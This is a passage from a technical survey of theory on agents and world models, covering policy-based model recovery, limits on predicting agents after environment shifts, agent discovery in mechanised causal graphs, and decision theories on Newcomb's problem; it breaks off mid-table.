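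The proof extends this to every set of optimal myopic choices. The same choices would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, whatever the probabilities in that environment are. An observer therefore can't use the choices to narrow down any individual probability, but can still infer that one action is at least as good as another.

In the clinic, an observer could work out exact probabilities from one-step decisions by mixing two shifts in known proportions. The observer has no similar way to measure one probability against another when the environment is fixed and goals concern only the next step, but goals that involve repeated attempts provide one.

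### Extracting a model from trained agents

The four researchers tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then tried to recover the transition probabilities using simple goals of the kind that Cifuentes later analysed. The average errors included these:

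| Training steps | Maximum depth 10 | Maximum depth 50 | Maximum depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents didn't meet the theorem's conditions, because at every depth and with every amount of training they had a failure rate of 1 on some goals. The procedure still recovered the probabilities fairly well, because the agents' average failure rate was low. The researchers measured the greatest depth at which the agents kept their average failure rate to 4%. The error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of this depth, as the theorem's bound does.

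Longer goals made little difference beyond a depth of about 50. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own imperfect knowledge of the environment. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries would be off by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the error in the table.

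All of these agents built a model from their experience and planned with it, although the procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can work even when agents are somewhat incompetent, but it doesn't show that agents trained without an explicit model acquire one. The evidence that they do is the theorem, which applies however the agent was trained.

*General agents contain world models* concludes that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. This contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations because the world is its own best model. The theorem doesn't settle the dispute, partly because the information in a policy may not be stored as a model. Another reason is that the either-or goals make the agent commit to a choice before it has tried anything. A robot that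 could test the button a hundred times before turning left or right would choose well without any prior knowledge of the button.

### When the agent does well only on average

The experiment suggests that a worst-case limit on failures is stricter than necessary. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Aran Nayebi requires only a low average failure rate across the either-or goals and allows the agent to choose at random. The proof treats each goal as a bet on "at most k" or "more than k" successes.

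One of these has a probability of ½ + m and the other ½ − m, where m is the *margin*. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, its chance of success falls from ½ + m to ½ + m − 2mw. As a fraction of the best possible chance, this shortfall is

δ = 4mw / (1 + 2m)

For a bet with chances of 75% and 25%, the margin is 0.25 and δ is two thirds of w. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on this bet can make the wrong choice at most 15% of the time. For a bet with chances of 51% and 49%, an agent that always chose wrongly would have a failure rate of only about 0.04, so we can learn little from its choice.

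Few bets are this close when there are many attempts. The number of successes in N attempts typically varies by an amount proportional to √N, so the number of close bets grows only in proportion to √N. The observer adds up the agent's probability of betting on "more than k" for every k from 0 to N. For an agent that always makes the better bet, the total is the median number of successes, and dividing it by N gives an estimate of the transition probability. Mistakes on close bets change the estimate by an amount proportional to √N/N, or 1/√N. Mistakes on the other bets change it by an amount proportional to the average failure rate, δ̄.

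Let γ be the margin below which a bet counts as close, which the observer can set anywhere between 0 and ½. The average error across all transitions is then at most

√((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) / √N + δ̄(1 + 2γ)/(4γ)

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With γ = 0.25, 10,000 attempts and an average failure rate of 0.02, the two main terms are about 0.017 and 0.03.

Unlike the worst-case bound, this one doesn't shrink to zero as the goals get longer. Suppose the robot believes the button works 60% of the time when it actually works 70% of the time. It will make the wrong bet for about a tenth of the values of k, however many attempts there are, and its average failure rate will stay near 0.1. An agent can also have a low average failure rate while knowing nothing about a small share of the transitions.

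Cifuentes also allows random choices but keeps the worst-case limit, and finds that the failure rate then has to be below one half. An agent that knew nothing about the button could toss a coin to choose between the two options, pursue its choice as well as possible, and always have at least half of the best possible chance of success.

### What the transition probabilities leave out

An agent intervenes on its environment when it chooses an action, so the transition probabilities normally describe the effects of interventions. Nayebi states this as an assumption. If the transition probabilities differ slightly from the true effects of the actions, the difference adds to the error in the recovered model.

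Counterfactuals remain undetermined, as in the clinic example. Suppose a light comes on half the time, whichever of two buttons a person presses. In one machine, a hidden coin toss determines whether the light comes on, and the buttons do nothing. In another, the coin toss determines which button turns on the light. Someone presses the left button and the light comes on. If they had pressed the right button, the light would still have come on in the first machine but not in the second.

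The two machines have identical transition probabilities, so these probabilities can't settle the question. No goal can settle it either, because an agent can press only one button for each toss. The exception is a deterministic environment, where a given action in a given state always has the same result, so the transition probabilities determine what would have happened under any other action.

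The transition probabilities can also leave out causal relations between parts of the same state. Suppose each state records whether a patient has a disease and whether they have a symptom. The transition probabilities give the chance of each combination at the next step but, as in the clinic's records, these chances could be the same whether the disease causes the symptom or the symptom causes the disease. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing which is true. If the symptom appeared one step after the disease, the transition probabilities would usually reveal the order.

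### Agents that cannot see everything

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state. Cifuentes proves that a version of it holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it, as long as the goals concern the true state. For example, with no time limit, a blindfolded robot acting at random would eventually press the restart button ten times. Its only real decision is whether to bet on "at most k" or "more than k", and for that it needs to know how well the button works.

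This robot would never find out whether it had achieved its goal. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes. If all states look the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from the policy. The result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, since acting at random would no longer be optimal.

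Nayebi uses goals about observations, in which the agent bets on whether a specified sequence of actions will lead to one of a specified set of observations. The probabilities of all such outcomes, given what the agent has seen and done so far, make up its *predictive state*. An agent can know these probabilities without knowing how the hidden states work, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations.

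Simple yes-or-no bets show only whether an outcome is more likely than not. Suppose a hidden coin toss determines whether a screen will show only zeros or only ones from now on. If zeros have a probability of 0.6, the agent should bet on any set of outcomes that includes the all-zeros sequence and against every other set. It should make the same bets if the probability is 0.9.

Nayebi's solution is to let the agent choose between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose the outcome has a probability of 0.72, and the observer offers ten lotteries with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on, up to 0.95. A perfect agent bets on the outcome in seven of the ten choices, so the observer estimates its probability as 0.7. In general, with K evenly spaced lotteries and an average failure rate of δ̄, the estimate's average squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

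A further theorem concerns the agent's memory. Suppose two patients look the same today, but their histories give one a 90% chance of relapse and the other a 10% chance. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way on both, so its average failure rate on the two bets is at least 4/9. An agent that does better must remember something that distinguishes the patients. Like Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, this result shows what the agent must remember but not how it stores the information.

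### One goal, or a limited set of skills

Most real agents can't pursue every goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent that maximises a single reward, and calculate how much its policy reveals about the environment. They start with an observer who considers all possible sets of transition probabilities equally likely. Learning which policy is optimal gives this observer exactly

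|S| log₂ |A| bits

of information, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With three states and two actions, for example, there are 2³ = 8 policies that pick one action for each state, and learning which is optimal provides three bits.

The proof uses a symmetry between policies. For any two policies, swapping the effects of their actions in every state where they differ turns each environment where one policy is best into an environment where the other is best. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, and ties are so rare that they don't affect the calculation. The result holds for any state-based reward that isn't the same in every state, with minor exceptions if only the first step counts.

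Three bits may be less informative than they seem, because they identify the best action in each state but not the probability of any outcome. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, and its optimal policy provides only about 46 bits about all of them combined. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves optimally, sees the whole state, and never acts at random or uses its memory. Harwood and colleagues leave imperfect agents for future work.

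An agent may also be competent at many goals while using only some of its possible actions. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents in terms of *affordances*, which are combinations of a state and an action in which the action usually has its intended result. For example, a state affords picking up a block when the robot's hand is next to it, but not when the hand is across the room. The paper proves that an agent that does well at long tasks using its affordances must encode an accurate model of those combinations. The agent need not model what happens in other combinations, such as when it tries to pick up the block from across the room.

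The agent can fail badly at some tasks, but the probability that its regret exceeds a set limit on a randomly chosen task is at most δ. If the limit is zero, δ is 0.01 and the tasks have a depth of 100, the probability that an estimate is wrong by 0.1 or more is at most about 0.0004. This bound assumes that failures at different tasks are independent. In practice they may not be, because an agent with a false belief about one action would tend to fail at many of the tasks that test it.

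Khetarpal and colleagues also had a language model predict the results of a simulated robot's actions, and used the predictions to search for a way to move blocks close together. With three blocks, a search over all actions found no solution within its limit of four simulations. When the language model first narrowed the actions to the state's affordances, the search took an average of 2.75 simulations. These results come from only four runs, but they suggest that a partial model can make planning easier. The experiment didn't test whether competent agents contain such a model.

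### What shifts and goals each require an agent to know

An agent that adapts to shifts and an agent that achieves many goals need different kinds of knowledge:

| Knowledge of the environment | One goal, many shifts | One environment, many goals |
|---|---|---|
| Causal direction between simultaneous variables | Required if they affect the utility | Not always required |
| Exact effects of the agent's own actions | Not always required | Required |
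| Variables that don't affect the utility | Not required | Required if they are part of the state |
| Counterfactuals | Not generally required | Not generally required |

*General agents contain world models* concludes that adapting to shifts requires strictly more knowledge than achieving goals. This is because an agent may need to know the causal direction between simultaneous variables to adapt to shifts, but not to achieve goals.

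But achieving many goals can also require knowledge that adapting to shifts doesn't. In the example of the two gardens, the sprinkler leaves the grass dry on 20% of rainless days in the first garden and never in the second. An agent that only has to adapt to shifts doesn't need to know how often this happens, but an agent with many goals does, because one of its goals might be to run the sprinkler on ten rainless days and have the grass stay dry at least once. The probability of this is about 0.89 in the first garden and zero in the second.

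A complete causal model includes all the transition probabilities, so an agent with one would know everything the goals require. But an agent can be robust for a single goal without a complete model. *General agents contain world models* leaves open exactly how much causal knowledge an agent needs to achieve many goals.

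## Can an agent's choices in a new setting be predicted from its past choices?

Developers may have to decide whether to use a system in a new environment after seeing it act in only one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can infer about an agent's future choices from its past behaviour. The observer sees the situations the agent faced, what it decided and how well things turned out. The observer also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility according to some structural causal model, but can't see that model.

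The model has to describe how the agent chooses, but it doesn't have to be a separate part of the agent. Bellot and colleagues cite a theorem by Joseph Halpern and Evan Piermont that an agent whose preferences among interventions satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it had such a model.

### Models that agree about the past

The main example is a medical program that chooses between treatments A and B. Of every 100 patients, 40 have high blood pressure. All 40 would recover with A, but only 20 of them with B. Of the other 60 patients, 20 would recover with A and 20 with B. The program has learned these rates exactly. Its next patients will also take a drug that gives everyone high blood pressure, and the program has this information.

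The drug changes nothing for the 40 patients who would have had high blood pressure anyway. But the program has never seen the other 60 with high blood pressure. It might believe that 40 of them would then recover with A and none with B, in which case it would expect 80 recoveries in total with A and 20 with B, and choose A. Or it might believe that none of the 60 would recover with A and all would recover with B, in which case it would expect 40 recoveries in total with A and 80 with B, and choose B. Both beliefs fit everything the program and the observer have seen.

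### Grounding

The observer needs some link between the agent's model and the world. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *grounded* in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities there for all the variables, whichever decision it makes:

P̂_d(v) = P_d(v) for every decision d

where P̂ is the probability according to the agent's model and P is the true one. Grounding doesn't require the agent to be right about what would happen after a shift.

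Groundedness is still a strong assumption. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) shows that an agent can keep false causal beliefs forever if the results of its own actions agree with them. For example, a doctor who treats every patient and sees them all get well might never find out that half of them weren't ill. An agent is more likely to be grounded if it sometimes tries each possible decision, as many systems do during reinforcement learning. The observer also needs the agent to have tried every decision in every situation, because otherwise the records don't show what the untried decisions would have led to.

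### How far the agent's expectations can vary

Suppose a shift fixes a variable Z at the value z, and the agent sees a context c that the shift doesn't affect. Let the utility U run from 0 to 1. To find what a grounded agent could expect from a decision d, the observer divides the cases into two groups:

- In some cases, Z would have been z without the shift. Fixing it changes nothing, so the average utility is the one in the records, E_d[U | c, z]. These cases have probability P_d(z | c).
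- In the remaining cases, the shift changes Z. The records don't show what happens then, so the agent could expect any average utility from 0 to 1.

The agent's expected utility for d after the shift is therefore at least

E_d[U | c, z] · P_d(z | c)

and at most

E_d[U | c, z] · P_d(z | c) + 1 − P_d(z | c)

The width of this interval is the probability that Z would have differed from z. No observer can narrow it without more information, because some grounded model gives a utility of 0 in every case where Z would have differed, and another gives 1. James Robins and Charles Manski derived limits of this kind around 1990 to estimate treatment effects from incomplete data. Bellot and colleagues apply the idea to an agent's beliefs.

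The table shows the intervals for two decisions, first when z is common and then when it is rare.

| Decision | Probability of z | Mean utility when Z = z | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, z common | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| B, z common | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| A, z rare | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| B, z rare | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.79 |

When z is common, the agent must expect at least 0.72 from A and at most 0.51 from B, so the observer can predict that it will choose A. When z is rare, the intervals for A and B overlap, so the observer can't predict which the agent will choose, even though A beat B by the same margin in the cases with Z = z.

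The lowest value for A is at most the probability of z under A, and the highest value for B is at least one minus the probability of z under B. The observer can therefore predict A only if the two probabilities of z add up to more than 1. If z is equally common under both decisions, it must occur in more than half of cases.

The clinic falls just short of this. Half of its patients have no symptom, and the painkiller removes the symptom from the rest. If utility is one minus the loss, the interval is 0.35 to 0.85 for treatment and 0.45 to 0.95 for no treatment. The observer can't predict what the doctor will do, because that depends on whether the doctor thinks the disease causes the symptom or the symptom causes the disease.

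### Ruling out decisions

Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* after a shift if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decisions.

The first theorem covers shifts that fix Z at a known value. The observer can rule out a decision if and only if some alternative's lowest expected utility is above that decision's highest. If no alternative meets this condition, some grounded model gives the decision its highest expected utility and every alternative its lowest, so the agent could choose it.

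The theorem also allows the shift to change which cases are in the context, which makes the intervals wider. Suppose that, of every 100 cases, 40 have both Z = z and the context c, and another 20 have a different value of Z. In the 40 cases, the average utility is 0.9 with A and 0.5 with B. The shift could bring all 20 of the other cases into the context, where their utility could be anything from 0 to 1. The expected utility of A is then between 36/60 = 0.60 and 56/60 ≈ 0.93, and that of B is between 20/60 ≈ 0.33 and 40/60 ≈ 0.67. These intervals overlap, so the observer can't use them to predict the choice. If the shift couldn't affect the context, and Z equalled z in 80% of cases there, the intervals would be 0.72 to 0.92 for A and 0.40 to 0.60 for B, and the observer could predict A.

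A second theorem shows how to use experience from several environments, each of which fixes some of the variables that the shift will fix. For each decision, the observer can take the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit from these environments. Suppose the shift fixes two independent variables, each of which would take its new value in 60% of cases anyway. Both would take their new values in 36% of cases, so the interval from the original environment is 0.64 wide. In an environment that already fixes one of them, the interval is 0.4 wide.

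An observer can sometimes find narrower limits than these combined ones, which Bellot and colleagues present as the best possible. With an experiment on each variable and records from the original environment, the observer has evidence about every case in which at least one variable would have taken its new value. These are 84% of cases, so the width falls to 0.16.

### Shifts that nobody has fully described

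A third theorem shows that if the agent knows only that something has changed about how Z gets its value, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data there is. The agent might believe the shift gives every patient a different blood pressure from before. Its experience then doesn't limit what it expects, so it could expect any one decision to be perfect and all the others useless.

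Information about the new environment helps. Suppose the medical program moves from young patients, 40% of whom have high blood pressure, to older ones, 90% of whom do. The observer assumes that the populations differ only in how patients come to have high blood pressure. Of every 100 patients, at least 40 would recover with A if they had high blood pressure. These could include all 10 patients who don't have it, so at least 30 of the 90 who do would recover with A. Between 10 and 80 of the 90 would recover with B. The program could therefore expect a recovery rate for these patients as low as 33% with A and as high as 89% with B, so the observer can't rule out B.

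Bellot and colleagues give a general condition under which such predictions are possible. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent that does not meet it may still be predictable.

### Assumptions that narrow or widen the limits

Knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the intervals far more than additional records from the same environment. Suppose the observer knows that Z and the utility have no common cause apart from a recorded variable W, such as age group. Then, for each value of W, the average utility at Z = z is the same whether Z took that value naturally or the shift fixed it. If the average under A is 0.85 for one age group and 0.95 for the other, the expected utility of A after the shift lies between these numbers. If the averages under B are 0.25 and 0.35, the observer can predict that the agent will choose A, even if z was very rare before the shift.

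In the clinic, we could predict that the doctor will treat everyone if we knew that the symptom has no effect on the disease or the utility, and that the doctor believes this too. If the doctor wrongly believes that the symptom causes the disease, the prediction will be wrong.

More realistic assumptions about the agent widen the intervals:

- **The agent's probabilities may be slightly wrong.** For the medical program facing the second drug, the expected recovery rate with A could originally be as much as 0.4 below the rate with B. Bellot and colleagues allowed the program's probability for any event to be wrong by up to 0.1. They estimated by random sampling that A could then be 0.55 worse, though a direct calculation gives 0.6.
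- **The agent may not notice small differences.** If it reliably chooses the better option only when the difference is greater than λ, the gap between the intervals must also be greater than λ. When z is common in the earlier table, the gap is 0.72 − 0.51 = 0.21.
- **The agent may have a different goal.** Suppose it counts at least 90% of the observer's successes as successes. This is never enough for a prediction, because the agent might count all the failures as successes too. If it also counts at least 90% of failures as failures, and every outcome is one or the other, A keeps an advantage of at least 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.9 × 0.49 − 1 ≈ 0.09 in the earlier example. Here 0.49 is the probability that B fails with Z = z.

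The observer can't predict anything without some assumption about the agent's goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that behaviour alone can't determine both an agent's goal and its model, because many combinations of the two lead to the same behaviour.

There is some evidence that beliefs inferred from behaviour can predict the decisions of real systems. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred language models' beliefs from their answers to questions about probabilities, then used those beliefs to predict their decisions. The most capable models came close to choosing one option whenever the inferred belief was above a threshold. Less capable models followed their inferred beliefs only loosely, so their decisions were harder to predict. These results support the assumption that capable models choose consistently, but the paper didn't test whether their causal beliefs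 hold after an intervention.

Bellot and colleagues also assume that the observer has unlimited data and that the environment contains no feedback loops. And an agent might not simply maximise expected utility. For example, if its developers trained it never to take a certain kind of action, it might refuse to make the decision that the bounds predict.

### Does the agent think its decisions are unfair or harmful?

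An observer may also want to know whether an agent believes it is treating people unfairly. Bellot and colleagues measure this by the *counterfactual fairness gap*, which is how much the agent thinks the utility would change if a person with the protected attribute z₀ had z₁ instead, while the decision stayed the same. The earlier standard of counterfactual fairness was based on whether the decision itself would change.

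If the average utility for people with z₀ is 0.6, the gap can be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.4. The interval always contains zero and has a width of 1. Nobody sees how the same person would have fared with a different attribute, so an agent's behaviour in one environment can't show whether it believes its decisions are unfair or close to fair.

Bellot and colleagues also consider *direct discrimination*, the effect of an attribute on the utility when everything else in the context stays fixed. They derive limits on this effect that depend on the data. For example, if everyone has the same context, half have the attribute, and the average utility is 0.9 for those with it and 0.3 for those without it, the effect is between −0.2 and 0.8. But these limits always include zero too, because hidden common causes could account for the whole difference between the groups.

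The paper's theorem on harm lets an observer use an agent's behaviour to put limits on its beliefs about harm, although the introduction says that these beliefs can't be inferred. Suppose each outcome is either good (1) or bad (0). A decision d harms someone, compared with a baseline d₀, if the outcome is bad but would have been good under d₀. The expected harm is the probability that this happens.

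The formula printed in that theorem is wrong, however. If both decisions always led to good outcomes, it would give a harm of 1, when the true harm is 0. The correct limits come from Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper from 2000 posted online in 2013:

max(0, E[U | d₀] − E[U | d]) ≤ harm ≤ min(E[U | d₀], 1 − E[U | d])

If 70% of patients recover with the usual drug and 60% with a new one, the new drug harms between 10% and 40% of patients. The share harmed is 10% if everyone who recovers with the new drug would also have recovered with the usual one, and 40% if everyone who fails to recover with the new drug would have recovered with the usual one. A grounded agent must believe the share is in this range. Shu and colleagues later extended such limits to treatments and outcomes with more than two values. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu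 and Li, 2026) proves that these extended limits are the best possible.

### Why a robust agent reveals more

These limits don't contradict Richens and Everitt's proof that an observer can recover a causal model from an agent's decisions, because that proof relies on stronger assumptions. Its observer knows what the agent would choose after every mixture of local interventions, and assumes that those choices are good. Bellot and colleagues consider an observer who has seen only one environment or a few, and who doesn't assume that the agent will do well in a new one.

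*World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent does well only at a limited set of goals, its policy can fit both the true model of the environment and a false one, so observing the policy is not enough to identify the true model.

A few more of the medical program's choices can reveal what it would do in a new setting. In its original environment, 60% of patients recover with A and 40% with B, so A is better by 0.2. Suppose the program can't tell which patients will take the second drug, but knows what proportion will. If it switches from A to B when this proportion reaches one third, it must be indifferent between them at that point. Let x be the advantage it expects B to have for patients who take the drug. Then x/3 = 0.2 × 2/3, so x = 0.4. The observer now knows that the program would choose B if everyone took the drug.

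The observer could learn this only by seeing what the program does when some patients take the drug, or by asking it what it would do. Bellot and colleagues don't use a system's predictions of its own choices, because these may not match what it does.

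## How are agents identified in a causal model, and how are they assumed to choose?

The results so far assume a diagram in which someone has already marked one variable as the decision and another as the utility. Marking them is easy in the clinic, because the doctor chooses the treatment. It is harder for a machine-learning system made of several programs that train together, and an analyst who marks the wrong variables can draw false conclusions about the system's incentives.

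In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a way to identify agents by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

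### Mechanised causal graphs

A *mechanised causal graph* adds a mechanism node M_V for every variable V, as in the test for relevant mechanisms, and also shows how the mechanisms affect each other. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's policy, so an arrow M_X → M_D means the policy depends on how X gets its value.

An agent can adapt to an intervention on a mechanism but not to one on a variable. For example, when researchers put a mouse in the same maze many times, permanently changing the maze is an intervention on a mechanism, while interfering with a single run is an intervention on a variable.

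The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in a maze of three squares in a row. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position (X) is the chosen square with probability 0.75 and the opposite one otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The object-level graph is D → X → U, and the location of the cheese is part of U's mechanism. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and with probability 0.3 if it chooses left.

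### Finding the decision and the utility

The first algorithm finds the arrows. To check for an arrow from one node to another, researchers hold all the other nodes fixed, change the first, and see whether the second responds. In the maze, they could put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time. Going left then succeeds with probability 0.7, so the mouse changes its policy, which reveals the arrow M_U → M_D. They could also make the floor so slippery that the mouse reaches its chosen square only 25% of the time. With the cheese back on the right, the mouse should again go left, which reveals the arrow M_X → M_D.

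The algorithm then picks out *terminal* arrows, which show what the agent cares about for its own sake. An arrow M_W → M_V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after researchers stop W from affecting anything else.
- V's mechanism no longer responds once researchers stop V from affecting anything else.

The mouse cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. If it were equally likely to get the cheese wherever it ended up, it would have no reason to respond to the ice, so M_X → M_D fails the first condition. The arrow M_U → M_D meets the first condition because U has no effects to remove, and it meets the second because a mouse whose choice had no effect on its position would have no reason to respond to the cheese. The second condition excludes things like weathervanes, which turn with the wind whether or not their direction affects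 anything.

The second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to construct the diagram. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. In the maze, D is the decision, U is the utility and X is a chance variable. If terminal arrows connect the mechanisms of two variables, those variables belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions. Every agent must choose optimally after every intervention on the mechanisms, and must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. Researchers must also be able to make each variable depend on its parents in any way they like. The assumptions exclude cases where a person and a robot share a utility. In such cases, the procedure treats them as one agent. It can also miss an agent whose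 decision affects its own utility only by changing another agent's policy.

Whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility also depends on which other variables the researchers include. Suppose an engineer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and the accuracy of the readings is the utility. If the researchers leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If they leave out the accuracy instead, it becomes the utility. Kenton and colleagues consider each description reasonable for its purpose. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether something like a thermostat has agency always depends on a choice of reference frame.

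### Errors from a wrongly drawn diagram

Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts. A *critic* estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor* learns to take the action with the highest estimate. Suppose one action brings a reward of 2 and another a reward of 5. Once the critic has learned this, the actor takes the second action. If the designers swap the rewards, the critic revises its estimates and the actor switches to the first action, so the system as a whole adapts to get more reward.

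An analyst might mark the critic as the only agent, reasoning that the actor only follows advice, and wrongly conclude that the system has no instrumental control incentive on the state of the world or the reward. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is the critic's estimate for the chosen action. In this diagram, a path leads from the critic's estimates to its accuracy without passing through the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues credit this objection to a private exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

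The mistake was to treat the actor's mechanism as fixed when it responds to the critic's. The discovery procedure finds this response and correctly identifies two agents. The incentive tests for one agent then don't apply, but the analyst can use a coarser diagram in which a single agent chooses actions to get reward. That diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the state. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) develops this idea of describing a group as a single agent. It proves that the group cannot be an agent in any interesting sense if its members' mechanisms are independent and the description of the group keeps all the information about its inputs.

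The redesigned recommender system has a similar problem, because its ordinary diagram doesn't show whether the prediction model learned from users whose opinions the system had already changed. If the model did, the mechanised graph has an arrow from the mechanism of the users' later opinions to the mechanism of the predicted clicks, and another from the mechanism of the predicted clicks to the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust the graphical incentive tests only when the mechanisms of the chance and utility variables don't respond to other mechanisms.

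### Adaptation as part of the definition

The definition excludes some systems that people often call agents. A thermostat would keep switching on the heater in a cold room even if the heater started to cool the room. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is, since they would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this. Similarly, a policy that stops learning after training is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

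An agent in this sense adapts to change by definition, so it would be misleading to conclude from Richens and Everitt's theorems that agents in general turn out to be adaptive and so must have causal models. The definition also requires much less adaptation than the theorems do. A mouse might follow the cheese as long as its choices have some effect, but not notice when the ice starts to send it the wrong way most of the time. It would still be an agent, because it responds to the cheese's location as the definition requires. If its chance of reaching the chosen square fell to 25%, it would still go right and get the cheese 30% of the time, instead of the 70% it could get by going left. With a regret of 0.4, it would be far from robust, and the theorems would imply little about what it knows.

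The proof that the discovery procedure works assumes a much better agent, one that chooses optimally after every intervention on the mechanisms. This is close to assuming a policy oracle with zero regret, but it is stronger in one respect because it includes changes to the utility's mechanism, which Richens and Everitt exclude. In the maze, moving the cheese changes the utility's mechanism, but it would be an ordinary shift in the environment if the modeller made the cheese's location a separate chance variable.

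*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) starts from Kenton and colleagues' definition but also requires that an agent can represent how its actions lead to outcomes. Anything that meets this condition already has some kind of world model, so adopting it would make the theorems' conclusion true by definition. Kenton and colleagues require only a change in behaviour, which leaves open whether an agent needs a model to produce it.

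### Newcomb's problem

A causal influence diagram also contains an assumption about how the agent evaluates its options. To find a policy's expected utility, the analyst inserts the policy into the diagram and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. This amounts to *causal decision theory*, which judges an action only by its effects. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls this theory the academic standard but objects that it gives poor results when other parts of the world depend on how the agent makes decisions.

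The best-known case is Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents Newcomb's problem with a decision D, a prediction P and winnings U, where D → U and P → U. The decision does not cause the prediction, which came first, but the agent's policy, M_D, affects both, through M_D → D and M_D → M_P → P. Three decision theories correspond to three calculations on this graph.

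*Causal decision theory* intervenes on the decision:

E[U | do(D = d), observations]

The intervention cuts the arrow from the policy to the decision, so the choice carries no information about the prediction. If r is the probability that the million is there, taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000r and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000r + $1,000, so the agent should take both whatever r is.

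*Evidential decision theory* treats the decision as a piece of evidence:

E[U | D = d, observations]

Taking one box is evidence of a policy that the predictor would have foreseen. Taking one box is therefore worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent should take one box.

*Functional decision theory* intervenes on the policy and ignores what the agent has observed:

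E[U | do(M_D = π)]

The intervention affects both the decision and the prediction, so the values are again $990,000 and $11,000. According to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent following causal decision theory imagines changing its physical act, while one following functional decision theory imagines changing the output of its decision procedure.

Evidential and functional decision theory disagree if the second box is also transparent. The predictor now puts the million in that box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the money, will take only that box. An evidential agent that sees the million can learn nothing more from its choice, so it takes both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the second box empty, so such agents win 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 on average. A functional agent takes only the second box when it sees the million. If it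 takes both when the second box is empty, it wins 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 on average.

A causal agent could do equally well here if it followed *updateless* causal decision theory, which chooses a whole policy in advance and doesn't update on what the agent sees. This variant differs from functional decision theory in a third problem, where two agents with identical source code play a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player 0. Defecting adds 1 to an agent's payoff whatever its twin does, so a causal agent defects. An evidential agent expects its twin to make the same choice, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. A functional agent also cooperates, because it imagines changing what the shared code does for both players. The updateless causal agent defects, because it imagines a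 physical change to its own policy that doesn't affect its twin's.

| Decision theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent, million visible | Identical twin |
|---|---|---|---|
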